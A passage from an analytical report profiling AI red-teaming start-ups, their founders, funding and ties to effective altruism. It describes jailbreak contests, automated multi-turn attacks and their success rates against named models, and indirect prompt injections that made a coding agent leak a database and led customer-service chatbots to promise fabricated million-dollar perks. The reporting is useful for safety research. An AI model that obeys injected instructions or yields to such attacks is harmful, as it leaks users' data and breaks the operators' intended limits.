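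RAND says that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for the work but doesn't name the donors, so it is unclear whether money from effective altruism contributed. RAND also doesn't say in the report whether it paid Lahav or his company. The acknowledgments name about 30 people, including Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, from which Coefficient Giving partly grew. He is listed among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, with no detail about what he did or whether he dealt with Lahav.

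On this evidence, Lahav's grade is a weak "joint work". Publicity for the report doesn't affect the grade. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) covered the report for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, but the guest was Nevo, Lahav's co-author.

The RAND work is more interesting than its grade suggests because it coincided with the company's founding. RAND published an interim version, with Lahav as second author, in 2023, the year he and Nevo founded the company. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described him at the time as an AI researcher. For the final report, the team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of companies developing frontier AI, the kind of people who would later decide whether to hire Irregular. There is no evidence that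 any of them became a customer through the project, but it could have given the new company contacts that are hard to get any other way.

This is the best argument for the one-network view in Irregular's case, although the network looks more like one of security specialists and developers than of effective altruists. Besides the developers' staff, the team interviewed six government officials who specialised in information security, six security industry experts, two insider-threat specialists and four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations.

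Omer Nevo's grade is "none found". The profiles in Calcalist and Globes and Sequoia's announcement mention no job, funding or joint project that connects him to effective altruism, and they don't quote either founder as identifying with it. But these are business profiles, and they name no backer before Sequoia and no early employee other than the founders. Any early grants and the backgrounds of the first hires are therefore ungraded. This is a serious gap, because a grant in 2023 or a first researcher from an AI safety nonprofit would count for more than anything known about the company's investors.

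### What Lahav's view of extinction shows

In November 2026 Lahav said at a conference in London that the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade was "very close to zero", Bloomberg reported. He was there partly to explain his company's test failures. He had an obvious reason to be reassuring, since his company was at the centre of an alarm about AI, but he may well have meant it.

His earlier remarks in the Sequoia interview are consistent with this. He distinguished harm, such as using AI to cheat pensioners out of their money, from extreme harm, such as disabling several parts of America's critical infrastructure at once, leaving cities without power and hospitals unable to work. He thought models could already cause the first but not yet the second. His example of extreme harm was a very large cyberattack, as one would expect from someone in computer security.

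Lahav's remark covers only a few years, though. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction in any given year would put the risk at about 0.4% over four years, which many people would call very close to zero, but at nearly 10% over a century. They could agree with Lahav and still regard extinction as the most important problem in the world.

A founder's opinions also aren't good evidence of where a company came from. Someone can start out in effective altruism and later find its fears exaggerated, or fear superintelligent machines without ever having met an effective altruist. Sequoia traces Lahav's interest in superintelligence to reading Isaac Asimov and other science fiction as a child. The remark makes it less likely that fear of imminent extinction decides what Irregular tests today, which modestly supports the separate-line view. But it isn't evidence of who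 helped Lahav and Nevo in 2023, since a founder could have taken the movement's money or hired its people without sharing any of its fears.

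## Gray Swan: founders from a university research group

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, the founders of Gray Swan, are professors at Carnegie Mellon University. Fredrikson, the chief executive, works on computer security and privacy. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* credits him with helping to establish model inversion, an attack that recovers information about a model's training data. Kolter, the chief scientist, developed early methods for building models with guaranteed robustness, meaning a proof that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. He runs the university's machine learning department, according to *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, and sits on OpenAI's board.

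In 2023 the two professors, their doctoral student Andy Zou and Zifan Wang showed that attackers could defeat the safety training of leading chatbots. This gave them the idea for the company, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translation of the magazine's 2026 profile of Gray Swan. Forbes dates the founding to 2023 and says OpenAI became the first customer less than a month after the launch, using Gray Swan's technology to test whether its o1 models would produce violent content or malicious code. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so Forbes presumably means Gray Swan's public launch in July 2024.

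Gray Swan owes more to academic machine learning than to penetration testing. Wing argues that security software traditionally looks for inputs already known to be harmful, but that nobody can list all the inputs that will make a language model misbehave, because its behaviour comes from training and not from written rules. Fredrikson and Kolter made a similar case in *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space podcast interview about why AI security is more than ordinary cybersecurity with AI added. They had studied these model failures for years before large companies would pay to prevent them, which supports the view that AI security is separate from cybersecurity.

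Zou's role at the company is less clear. In April 2025, AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou* described him as a co-founder and the chief technology officer. A year later, Gray Swan's funding announcement named only Fredrikson and Kolter as founders, and so did the two lead investors. The leadership page in Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists the professors, a strategy chief and a product chief, but no technology chief. The company doesn't explain the change in any of these places. Zou may have left, or he may still work there but no longer appear in material for investors and customers.

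### The money

Gray Swan announced its $40 million Series A on 28 May 2026. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) named Wing Venture Capital and Madrona as co-leads. The other investors were Obvious Ventures, Snowflake Ventures, Hudson River Trading, Samsung Next and Magarac Venture Partners. Forbes reported that the round valued the company at $200 million. If that figure includes the new money, the investors together bought a fifth of the company.

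Gray Swan had at least one earlier backer, Magarac. Searches found no first-hand account of a seed round, and its size and full list of investors are not established. The company's other known early income came from OpenAI's fees and a British government contract worth about £129,000, which Gorrell reported in July 2024. The contract was for work on safeguards and on measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. None of the known early money came from a philanthropic grant-maker, but the record is too incomplete to rule one out.

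By the time of the Series A, Gray Swan had more than 20 customers. Madrona says that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, had grown more than tenfold in two quarters, but doesn't give the starting figure, which may have been small. According to Forbes, AI developers still bring in most of the revenue, and the new money is meant to help Gray Swan sell to other businesses. Its best-known customer among these is the data company Snowflake, which uses Gray Swan's software and builds it into its own products. Snowflake praised Gray Swan in the funding announcement, but it also has a financial interest in the company, having invested through its venture arm.

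### The Arena

Gray Swan's Arena is an online platform where people compete for prizes by trying to make AI models misbehave. In one contest, they tried to get unreleased models to disclose medical records or reproduce the full lyrics of "Hotel California". Forbes interviewed a contestant, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, who had started because he found it funny to watch a model fail. In nearly a year he took part in more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. The prizes for a whole contest can also be modest, such as the $40,000 in bounties that Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertised for a championship in August 2024.

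For a developer, this is a cheap way to find out what thousands of inventive strangers would try. Gray Swan also gets something it can use again, since each attempt leaves a record of what the contestant did and how the model responded. The company says it has more than a million such records and uses them to train two products:

- Shade, a language model that attacks other AI systems automatically and changes its approach as it goes;
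- Cygnal, a filter that enforces rules set by each customer.

Developers can use the automated attacks to compare successive checkpoints of a model, different safeguards or rival models, according to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Snowflake uses Gray Swan's software to protect its AI agents from indirect prompt injection. The software looks for hidden instructions, such as one to email the company's unpublished earnings to a stranger, before the agent can act on them.

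The developers' contests thus help Gray Swan build the product it sells to everyone else. Irregular's Dan Lahav hopes to learn from developers what ordinary businesses will need later, but Gray Swan goes further by using the attacks themselves to build its product. This gives it a good reason to keep testing frontier models even if the fees are small. If a developer stopped cooperating, Gray Swan would lose a source of attacks as well as a contract.

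Informa Connect's *Gray Swan AI*, a company profile for a 2025 trade event, lists more than 12,000 active Arena members. The funding announcement of May 2026 lists more than 15,000, and the company's website later claimed over 23,000. Gray Swan doesn't say how often someone must take part to be counted. The crowd's variety and persistence matter more than its size, since a few hundred dedicated contestants could well find more flaws than 20,000 people who each tried once.

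### From one attempt to a hundred

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. Suppose that 1% of attempts against a model succeed, and that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that 100 attempts in a row fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A model that withstands 99% of attacks may therefore offer little protection against someone who has time to make many attempts.

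The attempts are probably not independent, however, because some targets are harder than others. If attacks always succeeded on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, the average success rate would still be 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task would also have only a 1% chance of producing a success. Attackers also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A contestant who has failed 50 times may have worked out what makes the model refuse, and Shade is built to adapt in the same way.

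VentureBeat reported that in Gray Swan's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, Shade's success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. The table compares these results with what two simple assumptions would predict. The first is that each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success against every target. The second is that attacks never succeed against 37% of targets and have about a 7.5% chance of success per attempt against the rest.

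| Attempts | Every target equally hard | 37% of targets never give in | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

The first assumption fails badly at 100 attempts. The second fits surprisingly well, but its two numbers were chosen to match the top and bottom rows, so only the middle row tests it. Other mixtures of easy and hard targets would also fit, and attacks on some of the apparently impossible targets might have succeeded on the thousandth attempt. Still, the results suggest that Opus 4.5 withstood many attempts in some situations and only a few in others. A bank deciding whether to use the model would want to know which situations were the weak ones, but the three percentages don't show that.

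When Opus 4.5 operated a computer and could reason at length first, none of Shade's attacks worked, even after 200 attempts. VentureBeat called it the first model to saturate that benchmark. The result was impressive for Anthropic, but the benchmark can't measure further progress by a model that already passes it completely, and someone may think of an attack it doesn't include. This is partly why Gray Swan needs a steady supply of new attacks from the Arena.

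Success rates are easier to interpret when the same attacks are tried on several models. On Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.1. All three developers are Gray Swan's customers.

### The claim of eleven system cards

In its funding announcement, Gray Swan said that 11 recent system cards cited it, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but it didn't list the 11. Forbes repeated the number and named two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos. Madrona, an investor in Gray Swan, said the company was the only outside security partner that Anthropic named in the Mythos card.

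There is some evidence that other cards may be among the 11. VentureBeat quoted a 6% attack success rate for harmful text from OpenAI's o1 card, which fits Forbes' account of Gray Swan's work on o1. VentureBeat's report on Shade's attacks makes Opus 4.5 another likely candidate. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan and OpenAI ran together, but it can't be one of the 11 because OpenAI published it in September 2026, about four months after the claim.

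The claim is plausible, but the total still depends on the company's word. It also gives little indication of how much work Gray Swan did for each card. A citation could mean weeks of attacks by hundreds of people, or a developer running one of Gray Swan's benchmarks without the company's help. Developers evidently consider the results worth publishing. It would be more interesting to know whether a poor result from Gray Swan has ever delayed a model, which can't be determined from a count of citations.

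### Zou and the Center for AI Safety

Gray Swan itself provided the best evidence against a separate lineage at its public launch on 16 July 2024, when it said its leadership team included two Carnegie Mellon professors and "two founders of the Center for AI Safety". Gray Swan's *Systems online* (2024) doesn't name the two founders, but one was almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. According to Gorrell, Gray Swan's website listed him at the time as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

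Zou is the most likely candidate for the other, because he was the only other known co-founder of Gray Swan who wasn't a professor. This is a guess by elimination, and no source found explicitly says that he helped found the center. His AI Frontiers biography doesn't mention it, and neither does his own website, although the available copy has no news after July 2023 and also omits Gray Swan.

Zou's link to Hendrycks is much better documented. His website lists nine papers, and Hendrycks is an author of eight, including all six from 2021 and 2022. Fredrikson and Kolter are authors of only two, and Zou had already written several of the listed papers with Hendrycks before the first of those. Several of the early papers are about whether AI systems behave morally. In one, Zou and his colleagues built text adventure games to see whether an AI agent could pursue rewards without harming anyone.

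Zou has also explained publicly why he cares about "AI Existential Safety". In *Andy Zou*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, he wrote that AI systems may soon surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and that he was building tests for deceptive and power-seeking behaviour. He has also been a mentor at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which has its own profile of him, also titled *Andy Zou*. He doesn't mention effective altruism in either place. His documented grade is "joint work", which would rise to "employment or funding" if he did help to found the center.

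Hendrycks's grade is "employment or funding" because he works for the Center for AI Safety, which has documented money from the effective altruism movement through grants from Open Philanthropy. He was still its executive director in June 2026, when the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced a new president and a sister institute in Washington. The center still looks to donors, and when it hired a chief operating officer, it gave him the task of building long-term philanthropic partnerships. Searches turned up no statement in which Hendrycks calls himself an effective altruist.

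There is no sign that the center passed any of this money to Gray Swan, but the two did share research. In June 2024, Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson, Hendrycks and others published a paper on making models more resistant to attack, which appears in Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*. A month later, Gray Swan launched with two products, an early version of Shade and a hardened language model called Cygnet. The company said "recent research" had shown that Cygnet resisted powerful attacks unusually well. It was probably referring to the June paper. If so, Hendrycks, who headed a nonprofit that the movement had funded, contributed to the research behind one of Gray Swan's first products, which would be a more substantial connection than being listed as an adviser.

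Fredrikson and Kolter get the grade "joint work" because of the same paper. Kolter has also spoken at a FAR.AI event, where Buck Shlegeris, who also works in AI safety, interviewed him. FAR.AI is an AI safety nonprofit. Scientists who work on AI safety can be expected to talk to others in the field, so this shouldn't raise his grade.

### Hendrycks and his shares

Gray Swan launched two weeks after Hendrycks testified in favour of SB 1047, the audit bill that his center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored, and critics accused him of a conflict of interest.

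Hendrycks responded the day after the launch. He said the bill required the kind of audit that an accountancy firm such as PwC carries out, which would check whether a developer had done what it said it would do, not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer these audits, and that as an adviser he had no part in any such work.

Gorrell found this unconvincing. He argued that an accountancy firm can only check records that exist, and that a tool like Shade could produce those records. A developer might therefore buy Gray Swan's software to satisfy the auditor, even if Gray Swan never audited anyone. Gorrell also noticed that Hendrycks called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as a co-founder.

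Gorrell was right that a law can create demand for a product without mentioning it. His inference about motive is weaker, since the center's fear of human extinction is enough to explain why it wanted AI models audited. But even without a bad motive, someone who can influence a decision has a conflict of interest if they would profit from one outcome, and Hendrycks was quite possibly in that position in mid-July 2024.

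On 25 July, nine days after the launch, Gray Swan announced that he would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and would continue as an unpaid adviser.

The value of the shares Hendrycks gave up is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten, which praises Hendrycks, wrote that he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company, evidently Gray Swan. That would be a tenth of the company at its 2026 valuation, but Gray Swan hadn't published a valuation in July 2024, and shares in a company that had just launched could easily have become worthless. Even so, few people give up a founder's stake within days because of online criticism. TIME reported that Hendrycks also held no equity in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which he advises, and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. Forbes now lists xAI among Gray Swan's customers, so giving up his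 Gray Swan shares also spared him a second conflict.

Gray Swan found customers and raised $40 million even though California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so its business didn't depend on the bill. This doesn't show what anyone expected in July 2024. The company does use regulation as a selling point, and its 2026 funding announcement warned that tightening rules around the world were raising the cost of AI systems without proper security.

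Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan and held shares in it, which matters more to the company's lineage than when he gave them up. He did not break with the company afterwards; its list of publications includes work with him from as late as September 2025.

The company has nevertheless come to look more like an ordinary security business. It called itself an "AI safety and security company" in 2024 and "the AI security company" by 2026. In January 2026 it hired its chief strategy officer, Rob Jenks, from the cybersecurity firm Tanium (Link, 2026, *Gray Swan Appoints Rob Jenks as Chief Strategy Officer*). A need for larger markets would produce this shift whatever the founders believed.

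Gray Swan's early ties to effective altruism are therefore much stronger than any found for Irregular, but they come through Zou and Hendrycks, not the two professors who lead the company. Fredrikson and Kolter had the expertise and reputation to start a company like this by themselves. But they might not have started this one in 2023, because Zou was the first author of the paper that gave them the idea, and he had learned much of his trade writing papers with Hendrycks.

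## Haize Labs and other start-ups founded by graduates and former laboratory staff

Three Harvard graduates, Leonard Tang, Steve Li and Richard Liu, founded Haize Labs to automate red teaming. In September 2026, its owners sold it to Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys small software businesses. Irregular and Gray Swan are still independent.

Sources disagree about when Haize Labs began. AI Engineer's conference profile, *Haize Labs*, gives 2023. *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* (Dina, 2026) gives 2024, as Tang did when he announced the sale. A September 2024 report that the company had reached a $100 million valuation after seven months also points to early 2024. Perhaps the founders started working together in 2023 and set up the company a few months later.

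That report came from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, and *Haize Labs*, a page about the company on the job site Simplify, summarizes it. According to 36Kr, the venture capital firm General Catalyst led the round behind the valuation, and Haize had earlier raised $1.05 million from angel investors. Haize's recruiting material puts General Catalyst's round at $12.5 million and lists the company as part of AI Grant, a start-up accelerator rather than a charity.

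The $100 million valuation is less certain than the amount raised, because DevCuration, a business news site, found no first-hand source for it. If the valuation is correct and includes the new money, the seed investors got an eighth of the company, and Haize, at seven months old, was worth half as much as Gray Swan in 2026.

The angel investors' $1.05 million matters more than the $12.5 million for tracing the company's origins because it came first. The summary of 36Kr's report doesn't name these investors, so they could have been AI safety researchers, software executives or the founders' relatives.

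### Searching for failures

Haize's approach borrows from fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it crash. Language models are harder to test this way because a bad answer doesn't crash the program, and because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words.

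An automated search deals with both problems by scoring the answers and using the scores to choose what to try next. Suppose a shop wants to know whether its chatbot will promise refunds that the shop doesn't offer. A program writes a batch of messages, sends them to the chatbot and scores each answer by how close it comes to such a promise. It then varies the messages with the best scores and tries again. If a story about a dead relative gets a more generous answer than a plain request, the next batch will include more stories like it. The shop ends up with a list of messages that make its chatbot fail, which it can use to test the chatbot again after a fix.

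Haize used a method called Cascade to extend the search to whole conversations, according to a copy of its home page from May 2025 (Haize Labs (2025)). A model that refuses a blunt request may comply after several harmless-looking messages. Haize also worked with the company Goodfire to apply mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to red teaming.

### Models as judges

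Haize uses language models to judge the answers of other models because an automated search produces far more answers than people can read. In Irregular's hacking tests, a program can check whether the model has found a hidden string, but there is no such check for whether an answer is rude, false or against a shop's refund policy.

Because a single judge makes mistakes, Haize's Verdict framework lets a tester combine several. One judge can check another's reasoning, or two can debate before the program combines their judgments. The simplest combination is a majority vote. If each of three judges is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If all three always make the same mistakes, a real danger when they are copies of one model, the vote is no better than a single judge.

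Automated search makes a judge's errors more serious. The program keeps whatever the judge marks as a failure, so it selects for messages that the judge misgrades as well as messages that make the chatbot fail. A customer could end up with a long list of reported failures in which the chatbot did nothing wrong. Somebody still has to read a sample of the answers, and the customer has to define what counts as a wrong answer in its own business.

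Haize later used similar judgements to train models. In its TournO method, several answers to the same question compete in small tournaments, and the training signal combines the results with a separate score for each answer. AI Engineer says the method is meant to train models for work in which nobody can directly check whether an answer is correct. The research is useful, but it moves the company from finding models' faults towards building models.

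### From developers to family restaurants

Haize's best-known customers in its first year were AI companies. 36Kr listed Anthropic and Hugging Face as users of Haize's tools. The company's home page in May 2025 quoted Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's work on adversarial robustness, calling its red-teaming service "extremely valuable". Companies choose favourable quotations for their home pages, but this one shows that an AI developer had used the service and was willing to be named.

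Haize's work for AI21 Labs, announced in December 2024, was already closer to ordinary business. The client was an AI developer, but Haize tested AI21's Jamba model against a code of conduct for the use of AI in companies. By May 2025, Haize's home page was aimed at businesses that had a promising prototype but didn't yet trust it enough to release it to customers.

*Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026) names Air Canada, Deloitte and Epic Games as customers alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. In an undated description of itself on the site Pampam, Haize also lists large banks and insurers and claims "insurmountable demand". In late August 2026, three weeks before the sale, AI Engineer described Haize first of all as a company that builds AI agents for enterprises. Testing had become one part of a larger service, in which Haize's staff examined a customer's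 data, developed an agent, compared it with human experts on data it hadn't seen, and taught the customer to run it.

The separate-line view predicts this move for a company under commercial pressure. Developers can build some of their own testing tools, and a bank that wants a reliable agent is likely to pay more to have the problem solved than to have it described.

Haize also worked for free for small businesses, which Nichols says included family restaurants and immigration law firms. This suggests that fear of human extinction was not the company's main concern, since a company formed around that fear would more likely have spent its spare time on tests for biological weapons or for models that escape human control. The evidence is modest because free work is also advertising, and Nichols reports that it helped attract Beacon.

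### The sale to Beacon

Beacon announced the purchase on 17 September 2026 and didn't disclose the price. Haize's team became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group, with Tang as vice president of AI research, and Li moved with him. Dina doesn't mention Liu, and according to DevCuration, Haize's team page named only Tang and Li as co-founders by then. Liu may have left earlier.

Beacon owns 45 software companies, whose products serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, including campgrounds, construction companies and public bodies. It plans to add AI to all of them from a shared platform. The new group will test agents before and after they go into use and have to work out with each company what a good answer is. DevCuration points out that a wrong campsite suggestion and a mistake in a union election have very different consequences. Tang already had some experience of this problem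 from working on ballot counting with TrueBallot, which Beacon also owns.

"The Fortune 500 will have no shortage of AI," Tang said of the sale. He thought it was harder to make AI useful to the businesses where most people work. His company's free work for restaurants makes this sound sincere, but he could be expected to say it about a buyer of campground software anyway.

General Catalyst invested in both companies. It had led Haize's seed round, and in June 2026 it was one of two firms that led Beacon's $225 million Series C, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Beacon Raises $225 Million Series C to Expand AI-Native Operating System*. It could easily have introduced the two companies, though no source says that it did. It also had less reason than an ordinary seller to insist on a high price, since it part-owned the buyer.

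The sale was probably not a great success for the seed investors. If they invested at a $100 million valuation, a sale at that price would only have returned their money. A venture fund whose few winners must return 18 times the stake would have needed a price of about $1.8 billion, or more if Haize later issued new shares. Beacon had raised a little over $500 million in the previous year and was using it to buy about one company a week. It could have paid partly in its own shares, but a price near $1.8 billion is very unlikely. Haize may have had excellent technology but been too small a business for its investors to keep waiting.

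### Fewer outside testers

The sale may leave developers with one fewer outside tester. Simplify notes that Beacon has published no plan for Haize's existing customers. The Haize team could continue to take outside work, but Beacon has 45 companies of its own that could take up the team's time. A team that tests its owner's products also has no particular reason to publish its findings.

The immediate loss is small, because OpenAI and Anthropic can still hire Irregular and Gray Swan, and Haize had begun to turn away from developers long before the sale. But any company whose investors need an exit could also be sold. METR has no owners who could sell it, so a buyer who wanted its staff would have to recruit them one by one.

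At least two other companies doing related work had been acquired by the time Beacon bought Haize. Dina links to a report that OpenAI bought Promptfoo, an AI security company. DevCuration mentions that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI, which worked on agent evaluation and reliability.

| Company sold | Buyer | Date | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haize Labs | Beacon Software | Announced 17 September 2026 | Owns software companies in many trades |
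| Promptfoo | OpenAI | By September 2026 | Develops frontier models |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey | By September 2026 | Sells AI software to lawyers |

Beacon and Harvey use AI in their products and bought people who could make it more reliable. OpenAI's purchase affects outside testing more directly, because any test Promptfoo runs on an OpenAI model is now internal. Three sales are too few to show how often such firms are bought, and the firms sold did not all do the same work. But the sales do show that a company that uses or develops AI may prefer to own its testers, and that investors in a young firm can find it hard to refuse an offer for the whole company.

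General Analysis and RunSybil, which both announced funding in the spring of 2026, mostly do work other than testing frontier models for developers. New companies that did such testing could make up for the losses.

### General Analysis and the generous chatbots

In March 2026 General Analysis sent an AI agent to argue with 55 customer service chatbots used by real companies. The agent persuaded 50 of them to give away things such as million-dollar gift cards and years of free home security, taking about three minutes with each. The giveaways totaled more than $10 million, according to the company's funding announcement (General Analysis (2026)).

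The 91% success rate is more informative than the $10 million total, which ten promises of a million-dollar gift card would account for. The announcement calls the perks "fabricated", so probably nobody could have spent them. Even so, a chatbot that promises a million dollars after three minutes of conversation is clearly not ready to handle refunds. The company doesn't explain how it chose the 55 chatbots or whether their owners had agreed to the test.

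The company had made a more serious finding in the summer of 2025, when its researchers examined Cursor, an AI agent that writes code, connected to a database through a tool from Supabase. They found that an indirect prompt injection in an ordinary support ticket could make the agent leak the entire private database. The programmer Simon Willison cited the case as an example of his "lethal trifecta", a system that holds private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out. The attack needs all three, because the attacker's instructions arrive in the outside material and the private data leaves in the messages.

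General Analysis was founded in 2025 by Rez Havaei, its chief executive and a former researcher at Cohere and NVIDIA, with Maximilian Li, an AI safety researcher from Harvard, and Rex Liu, a machine learning researcher at Caltech. Li and Liu are not the Steve Li and Richard Liu of Haize Labs. The company also advertises founders from DeepMind, but its announcement doesn't specify which of the three worked there. *General Analysis*, a profile by the investor 645 Ventures, lists the founders' backgrounds slightly differently, as Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind.

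Maximilian Li says nobody can prove an agent safe, and testers can only measure how often and how badly it fails. Gray Swan's Zico Kolter spent part of his early career on such proofs, but they covered only small changes to a model's input. An agent that reads e-mails and support tickets can meet almost any input, so Li is probably right about present systems. His position also suits his company, General Analysis, which sells this kind of measurement. According to 645 Ventures, the company trains its attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that work, and uses it against customers' live agents.

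General Analysis announced a $10 million seed round on 29 April 2026. Altos Ventures led the round, and 645 Ventures, Menlo Ventures and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator also took part. General Analysis is still small. Havaei told Axios that the company hoped to reach $2 million in revenue within 12 to 18 months and would then try to raise a Series A. Irregular, by contrast, already had millions in revenue when it raised its seed round. General Analysis describes its customers as businesses that use agents in support and finance, so there is little sign that it will take over the work Haize did for developers.

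### RunSybil: hacking with AI

RunSybil mainly tests other companies' software rather than AI models. Its AI agent, Sybil, tries to break into a running application by exploring it, getting past its logins, and combining small weaknesses until it reaches sensitive data. It then documents how it got in. Traditional penetration tests happen perhaps once or twice a year, while Sybil can repeat its tests whenever programmers change the code.

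Irregular measures how well AI models can hack, while RunSybil uses such models to hack its customers' software and find weaknesses. A model that hacks better is a greater risk in Irregular's reports but probably improves RunSybil's product. RunSybil's customers include the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, which, much like Notion, another customer, has software to protect.

Ari Herbert-Voss, the chief executive of RunSybil, grew up in a mostly Mormon community in Utah and spent time in online hacker circles until his friends "started getting arrested". Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, reports that Herbert-Voss was studying for a doctorate at Harvard when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. He thought it would change the economics of hacking, and sent demonstrations to Sam Altman and Jack Clark of OpenAI. Both were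 worried about misuse, and in 2019 he became OpenAI's first security research hire. He left in 2022, convinced that powerful models would greatly increase the threat from hackers, and started RunSybil as a research project. Vlad Ionescu, who had led red teams at Meta, co-founded the company with him in 2023.

RunSybil announced $40 million in venture capital in March 2026. Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, led the round, and a fund run by Anthropic and Menlo Ventures also invested. The company didn't disclose its valuation.

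Of these founders, Herbert-Voss and Ionescu most resemble the hackers and security professionals predicted by the separate-line view. Herbert-Voss was worried about dangerous AI as early as 2019, and Goldman traces the worry to hacking and a new language model, without mentioning effective altruism. His career shows that a person can reach this concern through computer security. It is weaker evidence about who founds companies that test frontier models, because RunSybil isn't one.

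### Harvard and the student groups

All three start-ups have a founder from Harvard. One possible explanation is student AI safety groups, where students discuss the dangers of AI and often begin their first research. Such a group could supply a start-up's founders and first employees without investing money, and an investor would be unlikely to mention the group in an announcement.

No available account of the three companies mentions a founder or early employee belonging to a student group. Herbert-Voss had joined OpenAI by 2019, and Harvard produces so many company founders that three more are not much of a coincidence. Maximilian Li is the most obvious person to look into because his company describes him as an AI safety researcher, but it doesn't say whom he worked with or who paid for the research. DevCuration reported that Haize's team page listed advisers with backgrounds in AI safety,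 but didn't name them.

The founders of all three companies remain ungraded because this evidence isn't enough for a grade. Sharma's praise doesn't connect Tang to effective altruism, since being a customer's trusted supplier isn't joint work. Herbert-Voss's job at OpenAI shows that he was close to a developer, but it would count as a tie to the movement only if OpenAI itself had documented ties to it at the time. "None found" would also be wrong, because reading articles about funding rounds isn't the same as searching the founders' papers, early jobs and student memberships. Li's research papers would be a good place to start, as those of Gray Swan's Andy Zou were.

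## Scale AI's evaluation unit: research inside a data company

Haize Labs and General Analysis each began with three founders and a small seed round. Scale AI had been selling data to AI developers for years before it set up its evaluation unit in 2023, and it already had workers who could test their models.

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016. Wang, then a student at MIT, wanted a camera in his fridge to tell him when the milk was running out, according to *Scale AI*, a profile by Sawhney, Maini and Schultz for an investment firm's research arm. He didn't have enough data to train it, and noticed that other students had the same problem with their AI projects. Guo had left Carnegie Mellon on a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to drop out and start a business. The two had met while working at Quora. Y Combinator, then run by Sam Altman, accepted them, and they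 raised $120,000. Guo left in 2018 to start a venture capital firm, so she had no part in the evaluation unit.

Scale first hired people to draw boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photos, so that self-driving cars could learn to recognise them. When chatbots became a business, it offered their developers a similar service for text. By 2025 it claimed to serve "every leading large language model" by preparing training data and testing performance (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*).

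### One workforce for training and testing

A chemist might read two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. A developer can use thousands of these marks to train the model to give answers that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer can also use them to report how good the model is, which is evaluation, and the chemist can do the same work without knowing which use is planned.

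By November 2023, many developers were already writing their own safety criteria and paying Scale AI's experts to apply them. Scale thought it wasteful for every developer to draft similar rules from scratch, so it proposed a common set of tests that it could sell to all of them. It took its first subjects, which included dangerous biological materials, cyberattacks and deceptive AI-generated content, from President Biden's executive order on AI. A company expecting new regulation would have chosen these subjects whatever its founders thought about human extinction.

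Using the same experts to write training problems and test questions is convenient, but it can give some models an unfair advantage. If the same chemists write both, a model trained on their problems may do well on the test because it has learned what they tend to ask. A model whose developer bought its data elsewhere would be at a disadvantage. A search for leaked questions would not detect this, because none were copied. There is no evidence that this has distorted any of Scale's rankings, but outsiders would find it difficult to check.

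The software for training and testing also overlaps. Scale builds training environments, in which an AI agent practises a task and receives an automatic score. A coding test has the same parts: a computer with a software project on it, an instruction, and a program that checks the result.

### From SEAL to Scale Labs

Scale hired Summer Yue to lead its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL). She had led research on human feedback for the chatbot Bard at Google DeepMind, so she too had a background in model training. SEAL launched its public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on its tests, in May 2024, according to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*.

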